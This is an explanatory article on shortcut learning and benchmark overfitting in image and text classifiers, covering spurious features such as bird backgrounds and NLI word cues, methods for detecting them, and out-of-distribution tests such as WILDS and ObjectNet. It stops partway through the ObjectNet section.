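# How to reduce shortcut learning and benchmark overfitting: varied data, counterfactual examples and out-of-distribution tests

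## What shortcut learning and benchmark overfitting are

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of birds into "waterbird" and "landbird". Its developers fit it to a training set of examples, each with its correct class (the label) attached, and then measure its performance on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the classifier to make its average error over the training examples as small as possible. A benchmark is a test set that many research groups share to compare scores.

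A high score can mislead in two ways. In shortcut learning, the classifier relies on an input feature that only happens to correlate with the label in the data at hand, and it fails where that correlation breaks. In benchmark overfitting, people have fitted the model, or their choice of model, to the particular examples in the test, so the score rises but the gain does not carry over to new examples of the same task. The two failures need different tests, as an example with small numbers shows.

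### A thousand birds

Suppose a training set has 500 images of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds. The background is water in 475 of the waterbird images and land in 475 of the landbird images. The other 25 images in each class have the opposite background. This is a toy version of Waterbirds, one of the datasets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so this training set has four groups.

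Suppose one classifier uses only the background, while another uses only the bird's shape and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background.

| Group | Photographs | Background classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |

An in-distribution test collects its examples from the same source and by the same process as the training data. On such a test, 95% of the backgrounds match again, so the background classifier scores 95% and the shape classifier 90%. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test has examples that differ from the training data in a known way. If the four groups each make up a quarter of the test, the background classifier drops to 50%, which is chance, and the shape classifier stays at 90%. Worst-group accuracy is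 a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 0% for the background classifier and 90% for the shape classifier.

Anyone who chooses by the ordinary test therefore chooses the wrong model, which scores five points higher. Standard training also favors the background rule, because that rule makes 50 mistakes on the training set and the shape rule makes 100. Giving the classifier both cues would not help either. If shape errors are independent of the background, the two cues disagree because of a shape error in 9.5% of photographs (95% × 10%) and because of an odd background in only 4.5% (5% × 90%), so the most accurate policy on this data is to follow the background every time.

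Whether the shortcut is wrong depends on where the classifier will be used. As long as more than 90% of backgrounds match, the background classifier remains more accurate on average, though it will still misclassify every duck on a lawn.

### Fitting the score to the test

Benchmark overfitting can happen even when a classifier uses the right feature. Suppose a team trains 100 variants of the shape classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, tests them all on the same 1,000 photographs and reports the best score. Chance typically moves each score by about one percentage point in either direction. If the variants make their errors independently, the best score will average a little above 92%, but the variant that earned it will still score about 90% on new photographs. Real variants share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

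| Case | The benchmark | Fresh photographs, same source | Balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: background classifier | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Benchmark overfitting: luckiest shape variant | about 92% | 90% | 90% |

The middle column shows the difference between the two. Testing on new photographs from the same source reveals the inflated score but not the shortcut, because the backgrounds match as often as before. The shortcut shows up only when the backgrounds change. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's test examples in the training data, can inflate a score in the same way as the team's repeated tries.

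Shortcut learning and benchmark overfitting differ from ordinary overfitting, which the standard test set reveals because a model that has memorised its training examples does badly on it. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay by three machine learning researchers, argues that shared benchmarks brought fast progress but also gave researchers strong incentives to improve on existing scores instead of understanding their algorithms or the benchmarks.

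### Why the training data cannot settle which feature to use

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of shortcuts, bringing together failures that researchers had studied under names such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". In this report, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on tests like it, but fails when conditions change. The paper sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training examples. Some fit the training examples but fail on new ones from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, while the intended rule works on all three.

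Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small neural network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy drops to chance when position no longer matches class. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Nobody could tell from those images alone which rule was intended. People say "shape" because they already expect it to matter, while a network's biases come from its design. The researchers point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have learned the position shortcut.

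The same thing happens with real data. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

The bird photographs are less ambiguous than the stars and moons, since 50 of them contradict the background rule. Even under standard training, a shape classifier that was right more than 95% of the time would beat one that relied on the background. But that would only show which rule fits the data better, not which one the makers want. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, observe that somebody might want to sort birds by habitat. In the same photographs, the background would then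 be the relevant feature and the bird's own traits the spurious one.

The general name for the problem is underspecification, after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), that paper showed that models with equivalent training performance commonly behave differently on data in deployment.

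Whether a bigger dataset helps depends on where the correlation comes from. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world, like ducks on water, from correlations that the sampling creates, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water, because most ducks in a random sample would still be on water. If the 95% match stayed the same, the two bird classifiers would rank the same on a million photographs as on a thousand.

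### Why training tends to arrive at the easier rule

When several rules fit the training data, training often ends at the one that is easiest to learn. It is hard to define "easy" without being circular.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built datasets with two hidden features. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The second was no more predictive, and usually less so, but they amplified it in the input. With enough amplification, networks relied on the second feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models, and a single hidden layer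 of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

The same researchers then drew images with a coloured circle and a coloured square, and found that a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less well. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the bird does, which is a plausible reason why networks rely on it. In the bird example, the background is also the better predictor, at 95% against 90%, but these experiments suggest that a network could favour the background even if the bird's shape were the better guide.

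In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that shortcut learning occurs in one simple model. They study a two-layer network whose correct label depends on whether two input coordinates agree or differ, while a third coordinate matches the label in most examples. The network learns the third coordinate first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority of examples, where the third coordinate matches the label, with a wide margin, learning slows and the true rule stays suppressed. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, the same result as the background classifier's in the table above. But the theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero. For a constant share, such as the 5% among the birds, they have only preliminary evidence,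 which suggests a milder effect in which the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without forgetting the spurious one.

How much data would it take to move a network off the shortcut? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule has two parts:

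total cost = bits to describe the rule + (number of examples × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained)

The first part is fixed and the second grows with the data. With enough examples, a complex but more accurate rule therefore gives a shorter total than a simple one, because the bits it saves on labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. Suppose the simple rule were right 95% of the time and the shape rule 99%. They would leave about 0.29 and 0.08 bits per label unexplained, respectively. If the shape rule took 2,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it would give the shorter total from roughly 9,700 photographs onwards. If it were right only 90% of the time, as in the original example, it would never do so, because it would save no bits on labels.

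In tests on coloured handwritten digits, the crossing points that this theory predicted correlated at 0.976 with those observed in trained networks. A second crossing occurred when the images also carried watermarks that revealed their source. With enough data, networks stopped using the digit's shape and relied on the watermarks, which predicted the label better in training but were useless elsewhere. More data from the same sources can thus help up to a point and then hurt. The theory assumes that the rules share no features, though, and Marty and colleagues concede that real tasks are messier.

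An easy feature does not always keep a network from learning a harder one. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image joined a simple handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half revealed the label. None of the networks they trained used the photograph, even with larger models or extra regularisation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same images and reports that networks do learn the photograph, based on an analysis that counts the top-ranked components as the features a network has learned. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how easy a feature is. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points to the features with the most variance, often background or colour. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks use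 a few coarse, low-frequency components of an image even though the many fine ones predict better. These measures may well overlap, but for a new dataset they can only suggest possible shortcuts, not confirm which ones a network will use.

### What "causal feature" can mean

Papers often call the feature that a classifier ought to use the causal one. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, define a spurious association as one due to confounding, such as a common cause of the feature and the label, rather than a causal path between them. One way to test for this is to imagine changing the feature and check whether the label still applies. As they put it, "the beach is not what makes a seagull a seagull". Similarly, a duck is still a "waterbird" if a meadow replaces the lake behind it.

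That deals with the background, but the bird's shape is harder to classify. If a causal feature must cause the label, shape does not qualify, since a bird has webbed feet because it is a duck. Many labels cause their features in this way, a relation researchers call anticausal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) gives the example of a handwritten digit, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) say that the writer's sentiment causes the text of a product review. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) say in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine learning tasks are anticausal. Kaushik and colleagues allow for causation in either direction when they state their test. The shorthand "causal feature" leads to the misreading that the feature must cause the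 label.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues prove in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) that when a classifier ignores a spurious feature, the statistical pattern in its predictions depends on the causal direction. Where the label causes the features, its predictions should be independent of the background within each class, so it should recognise waterbirds equally often on land and on water. Where the features cause the label and a common cause creates the spurious link, its predictions should be independent of the background overall. Applying the second condition to the birds would be a mistake, because a perfect classifier answers "waterbird" for 475 of the 500 photographs with water in them and for 25 of the 500 without, and a penalty on that difference would penalise correct answers.

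Selection, like confounding, can create spurious links. Veitch and colleagues describe a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be correlated in the dataset because of the review minimum.

We can avoid these disputes by defining a core feature as one whose relation to the label holds in every setting where the classifier will be used. This is close to the usage of Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, who define robust features as those whose joint distribution with the label stays the same between training and testing. Other papers use "causal" or "invariant" to mean much the same thing. Taken strictly, the condition is too demanding. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that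 the word "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, even though it bears directly on the verdict in both cases. It seems sensible to let the strength of the relation vary somewhat, as long as its direction stays the same.

Anyone applying the definition also has to specify the settings, which can't be calculated from the training set. For example, shape is a core feature for someone who will photograph birds in zoos, gardens and harbours.

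### The same terms in text

Much of the research on shortcuts uses text instead of images, and one task recurs in it. In natural language inference a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). The instructions to the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 such pairs, contain a simple case:

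- Premise: "Two dogs are running through a field."
- Hypothesis: "There are animals outdoors."

The label is entailment. It would be contradiction if the hypothesis were "The pets are sitting on a couch", and neutral if it were "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected the pairs by showing workers the caption of a photograph as the premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, the task is largely anticausal, like the digits and the reviews.

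The core feature here is the relation between the two sentences. A word in the hypothesis cannot determine the label by itself. But if many workers use "not" or "nobody" when they write false captions, negation will correlate with contradiction throughout the dataset, and a classifier can score well on those pairs while ignoring the premise. It is then likely to mislabel an entailed hypothesis that contains "not", as with the duck on the lawn.

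## Finding the shortcuts in a dataset and a trained classifier

The background matches the label in 95% of the thousand bird photographs, whichever classifier someone trains on them, yet only one of the two classifiers uses it. A correlation in a dataset shows that a shortcut is available. Whether a particular classifier takes it is a separate question, and answering it means running the classifier. The search therefore has three steps:

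1. List the suspects, meaning features that may go with the label without being what the label is about.
2. Measure how well each suspect predicts the label in the training data.
3. Intervene. Change the suspect in a set of inputs, keep the correct label the same, and see whether the classifier's predictions move.

The list of possible shortcuts starts with how people made the data, including who wrote or photographed the examples, what instructions and equipment they had, and which source supplied which labels. A radiographer could probably have identified the metal tokens in the hospital X-rays as a possible shortcut before anyone trained a network on them. Where nobody has that kind of knowledge, researchers can use statistics to look for possible shortcuts.

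### Training on part of the input

When a task needs two pieces of input, a quick check for shortcuts is to train a classifier on only one of them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes reducing every training and test example to the chosen part, training a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and testing it on the reduced test set. In natural language inference, this usually means keeping the hypothesis and dropping the premise. Nobody can tell whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a sentence they haven't seen, so such a model ought to do little better than guessing.

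On SNLI it does much better. In December 2025, Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a small text network, in both ways. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, where guessing gives 33.3%. (The rest of that paper uses language models to write new training pairs.)

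Two groups had found the same thing in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reached 69.0% and ran the same check on nine other datasets. Its model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. One of those six had been generated automatically from older annotations, and there the model scored 86.6% without the premise, while the best published system with the premise had scored 80.6%.

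Negation in false captions is one giveaway, and Román Jaimes describes two more. To write a true sentence, workers generalised, for example by describing a dog in a field as an animal outside. To write a neutral one, they added a purpose that the caption didn't state, such as practising for a race.

A dataset that scores low on this check may still contain a shortcut, because the shortcut may depend on both parts of the input together. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two words together identified the label, but neither did alone, so a model given only one part could only guess. A model given both could label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

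They also found a milder case in SNLI itself. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised the score to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the model had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was about a crying boy and the added word was "camera". In similar training pairs, children in front of cameras were smiling.

A high score from the hypothesis alone also doesn't show what a classifier does when it has both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the text network RoBERTa on SNLI and got 70% accuracy with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They then picked test examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-counting model got right, and rewrote only the premise by hand so that the label changed. A classifier that ignored the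 premise would mostly have kept its old answers, which were now wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, and the word-counting model got 16%.

RoBERTa did much worse on some pairs than its average suggests, though. It was right on 90% of the pairs that went from contradiction to entailment, but on only 42% of those that went from neutral to entailment. The network clearly uses the premise but does not always use it enough. Román Jaimes suggests that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. The check doesn't support a claim that strong, although 61.6% is a more informative baseline than 33.3% for judging a score on SNLI.

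### Counting words

The hypothesis-only check does not show which words give the label away. The obvious measure is the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label, but a word that occurs once always has a share of 100% for some label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a statistic that takes the number of occurrences into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

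n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, which is one third in SNLI. The result is the gap between the two shares, measured in standard errors. The first three rows below use counts that Román Jaimes gives for the SNLI training data, and the last row is invented.

| Phrase | Occurrences (n) | Share labelled contradiction (p̂) | z |
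|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 100% | 60 |
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 86% | 68 |
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | 33 |
| a rare phrase | 3 | 100% | 2.4 |

For "is sleeping", the standard error is √(1/3 × 2/3 / 3,737), or 0.0077, and the gap of 0.527 is 68 times that. Gardner and colleagues test 28,000 words at once and set a strict threshold to allow for it, which works out at a z of about 5. The rare phrase falls short despite its perfect share. (The formula is only an approximation for so few occurrences.)

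"In the" passes the test easily, mostly because it is so common. A classifier that answered "contradiction" whenever it saw the phrase would be wrong 58% of the time. Román Jaimes ranks phrases by the logarithm of the count multiplied by the logarithm of p̂/p₀, which puts "nobody is" first and drops "in the" from the top fifteen. For listing suspected shortcuts, z better shows whether a correlation is real, and p̂ better shows how much a classifier could gain from it.

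Weak correlations may still affect a classifier's predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a network trained on SNLI. For each label, the network's confidence in that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the network treats the same words in a sentence.

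As with the bird photographs, more data from the same process does not help. Suppose "amazing" would otherwise occur equally often in positive and negative reviews, but a writer throws away a share r of the negative examples that contain it and draws again. Gardner and colleagues show that the positive share among examples with "amazing" then becomes 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is one half. A larger dataset only makes this correlation easier to detect and learn.

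### Whether any single word should predict the label

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task with no such correlations a competency problem. In a film review, "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader takes in the rest before judging. Reviewers mostly use the word in praise, but that is a fact about word frequencies. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to sort film reviews would do well to exploit this pattern, but they don't count that as understanding.

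Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this lumps together two kinds of correlation. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with a positive label if the reviewers like pizza. Other reviewers might not like it, but it is hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

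Correlations of this kind also arise without any bias in the usual sense. In Eisenstein's toy language, each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The verb and the adjective would each be uncorrelated with the sentiment only if reviewers negated exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones, which nobody does. Even in such a balanced dataset, the label would still depend on the adjective, so a lack of correlation does not show that a word is irrelevant.

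Balancing how often each word appears with each label does not remove every shortcut either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label. A model that memorises the word pairs will still label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would only move the problem to longer phrases, and a dataset balanced for every combination of words would leave a model nothing to learn.

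The objection seems right about what "spurious" should mean. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) supports it with a different argument. It separates features that have no bearing on the label from features that the label partly depends on, and points out that a classifier should not be made to ignore the second kind. "Not" is presumably of the second kind, since deleting it usually changes what a sentence entails. The z-statistic is still useful for listing candidate features, but someone who knows the task has to review the list.

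### Editing the inputs

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes two kinds of intervention. An invariance test changes something irrelevant to the label, so the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that reverses the correct label, so the prediction should change too. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises are a sensitivity test, as are contrast sets, which experts write by hand. The invariance test is more direct when a particular feature is the suspected shortcut, because the edit removes that feature and, ideally, nothing else.

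Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole search, from list to intervention. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two older text networks whose shortcuts earlier research had already documented, after training both on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied texts. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short executable rule, such as "the hypothesis contains *no*, *not* or *never*". It produced 625 candidates.
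2. A second language model checks each rule against its description and sends faulty ones back for repair. After the removal of duplicates, 172 rules were left.
3. The program runs every rule on 5,000 examples and tests whether the pattern goes with a label more often than chance would explain. A rule must pass on one part of the data and again on another. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten best.
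4. The program looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier gives that label no more often there than when the pattern is absent, it drops the rule. All ten rules survived for both networks.
5. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The rule confirms that the pattern has gone, another model checks the meaning, and failed edits go back for another try.
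6. The program subtracts the classifier's probability for the suspect label before the edit from its probability afterwards. A clear and statistically significant drop counts as reliance on the pattern.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Each model relied on the same patterns in all three training runs. The table lists five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so 1 means no association.

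| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples | Change after edit (points) | Relied on by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
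| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | neither |

The last row is weaker evidence than Ravuru and Srivastava suggest for their claim that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a network will rely on it. The pattern occurs in only about 20 of the 5,000 examples, and the average drop of 7.4 points is close to the drop for ordinary negation, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance. The difference between the two networks is better evidence. Three patterns that moved BERT's predictions moved RoBERTa's by less than three points, even though both networks had learned from the same data.

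Two sets of film reviews provide a useful control for the method. In each, it found ten strongly predictive patterns, all of them sentiment words such as "stupid" and "superb". Thirteen of these patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them. But an edit that has to preserve the sentiment will probably replace a word with a similar one. The result therefore rules out dependence on those particular words, but not on sentiment vocabulary in general.

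A third dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. The proposed rules picked up six of its eight annotated identities, including Black, Muslim and Christian, whereas the ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults. Removing the identity terms cut the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points. The pattern with the largest effect, about 67 points, was derogatory terms such as "idiot", which many people would consider a good reason to label a comment toxic. The program can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but not whether it should use it.

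In a check of 100 edits, six had changed the correct label. An edit also can't hold everything else in a text fixed, and when several patterns occur together, the program removes them all at once, so the measured drop is an upper bound on what any one of them contributes.

### Traces of the camera

Images can contain possible shortcuts that nobody would see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The possible shortcuts they examined were traces of the camera and of later processing, such as focal length, camera model and the strength of JPEG compression. These traces correlate with what a picture shows. For example, in a collection of about 40 million captioned web images, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

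To find out whether encoders record such traces, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to predict the camera or the processing from only the numbers an encoder produces. Its accuracy was well above chance. To test whether this information also interferes with classification, they classified each test image twice by its nearest neighbours among labelled images. In one run, images of the correct class had the same processing as the test image and all others had different processing. In the other, images of the correct class had different processing and all others had the same processing as the test image. If processing had no effect, an encoder would score the same in both runs, so the gap between the two scores measures how much processing affects the result.

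They then created the correlation themselves by recompressing the training images of ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. They used 22 JPEG settings and tied one setting to each category with varying strength. The stronger the tie, the better the networks they trained could identify the settings, and the larger the gap became. When the tie was strong, accuracy fell on the ordinary test images and rose on test images with the same tie. The networks also became better at identifying the make of camera, which the researchers had not manipulated.

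The tie in the original ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and weak artificial ties caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The problem may therefore be small for a standard photo collection, but it could be large where each class comes from its own device. Adding random blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion during training reduced the sensitivity considerably.

A visible shortcut can appear in different places in different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, start from heat maps that show which regions of an image contributed to a prediction. They compare the maps of three networks: the one under audit, one they trained to predict the suspect feature, and one they trained on the real task with data roughly balanced for that feature. They count a region as evidence of the shortcut where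 the audited network's map resembles the feature-predicting network's map in ways that the balanced network's map does not explain.

An earlier version of the method averaged over the whole dataset to produce a single map. The new version keeps a map for each image and then groups similar ones. In five datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of chest X-rays, it found several recurring patterns with different error rates, so an auditor can go straight to the images where the network fails most. But it can only locate a shortcut that somebody has already named, because training the second network requires labels for the suspect feature.

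### Shortcuts that nobody listed

Some methods need no list of suspected shortcuts, which helps when a shortcut is missing from every list. They start from either the classifier's errors or explanations of its predictions.

Error-based methods look for slices, which are sets of similar examples on which a classifier does unusually badly. Several of these methods group examples using both the network's internal representations and its mistakes. They would probably find the waterbirds on land if applied to the background classifier. A person still has to work out what the examples in a slice have in common, which *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) identifies as a weakness of one such method, Spotlight. Two slices may also come from the same fault. In an experiment in *HiBug2* (2025), repairing a model's errors on one slice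 improved its accuracy on others.

It is hard to know how much these methods miss. *HiBug2* notes that the field has no standard evaluation. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a common score that takes the ten most typical examples of each discovered slice and counts how many belong to a slice the researchers already knew about, so it measures only the recovery of known faults. If every waterbird in the data were on water, a classifier that relied on the background would make no mistakes on waterbirds, leaving no errors to cluster.

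Explanation-based methods can find shortcuts even when the classifier makes no errors. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters heat maps across a dataset so that a person can look through the recurring patterns. Researchers using SpRAy found a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy struggles when features are complex and when very few examples break the correlation, which is typical of strong shortcuts.

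The most direct test of whether a method can name a shortcut that nobody listed in advance comes from audio classification. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. They masked short stretches of each clip to find those that most affected the prediction, and had six audio-language models describe what remained. A language model condensed the descriptions into concepts, and they kept only concepts supported by at least three of the six models.

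Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse on clips without the second sound, which showed that they had learned the shortcut. The method identified three of these shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speech for liquids. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it reported only "continuous sound", which a listener would have to interpret. For the fifth classifier, which had not learned to use the sound of a clock, it reported no clock. It also mislabelled a small dog's high-pitched noises as "sneezing", so its output needs checking by ear. The test covered only five pairs of sounds, all chosen by researchers who knew the answer.

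Inspecting single neurons may not be enough to find a classifier's shortcuts. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scores each neuron by how much it depends on spurious features and reports that networks only partly separate these features from others.

All the explanation-based methods work best on shortcuts that can be located in the input and named. JPEG compression leaves traces across a whole image, so a heat map can't single out a region and a caption is unlikely to mention them. UNMASK similarly misses writing style and topic, which can't be stated as a short rule. Stojnić and colleagues could measure the traces left by the camera because they already suspected they were there.

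## Building a test on which the shortcut fails

Once somebody suspects a shortcut, they can build a test on which it gives wrong answers. The bird test with balanced backgrounds is one example. With real data, researchers mostly use five kinds of OOD test, which differ in cost and in what they would miss.

| Kind of test | Who makes it | Main cost | Shortcut it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from a new source | People with access to several hospitals, cameras or regions | Labelling data from sources kept out of training | One that also works at the new source |
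| The same objects in unusual settings | A team that can direct photographers | Taking new photographs and discarding bad ones | One based on a feature the team did not vary |
| Balanced groups | Anyone who can label the spurious feature | Finding enough examples of the rare groups | One based on a feature nobody labelled |
| Challenge set aimed at one rule | Someone who can state the rule | Expert time to write sentence templates | One based on any other rule |
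| Contrast set | Experts on the task, ideally the dataset's makers | Usually one to three minutes per example | One whose cue changes along with the label |

### Data from a new source

The most direct test keeps every example from some sources out of training and tests the classifier on those sources. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, adapted ten existing datasets for tests on real shifts, with help from experts in each field. These are four of their results for standard training:

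| Task | New source | In-distribution score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Another hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photographs | Other camera traps | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Fields in other regions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Completing computer code | Other code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Drops like these may occur because the new source is harder, not because a shortcut failed. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and crowded wheat heads are harder to tell apart. To test for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included the new regions, then tested both models on those regions. The wheat row compares those two models, so the difficulty of the fields can't explain the 13.7-point gap.

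The tumour row has no such control. Its two scores come from different hospitals, and there is only one test hospital, so some of the gap may be due to that hospital's slides. Accuracy at the test hospital also varied a lot between repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

Real shifts don't always hurt performance. Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS that showed large drops, and they list others that they left out. For example, classifiers that named the objects in driving scenes lost little accuracy when the weather, time of day or location changed. WILDS therefore cannot show how often a new data source lowers performance. Koh and colleagues also ask developers to report both OOD and in-distribution accuracy, because the two often rise together across models.

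This kind of test would probably fail to expose the bird shortcut. Ducks sit on water in other countries too, so a classifier that relies on the background could do well on photographs from a new continent.

### The same objects in unusual settings

Researchers can also break the correlation on purpose. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. The researchers randomly assigned each photograph a room (one of four), a camera angle (one of three) and a rotation of the object (one of 50). The workers' phones showed the required pose using an animated box instead of a picture of the object, because a picture might have steered them towards typical examples.

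The workers took 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000. Each photograph took about a minute and a half, and workers earned an average of $10 an hour, so wages came to about $24,000, or 48 cents per usable photograph, excluding checking and software. Many workers who didn't own an object photographed one on a screen, which accounted for 23% of the images.

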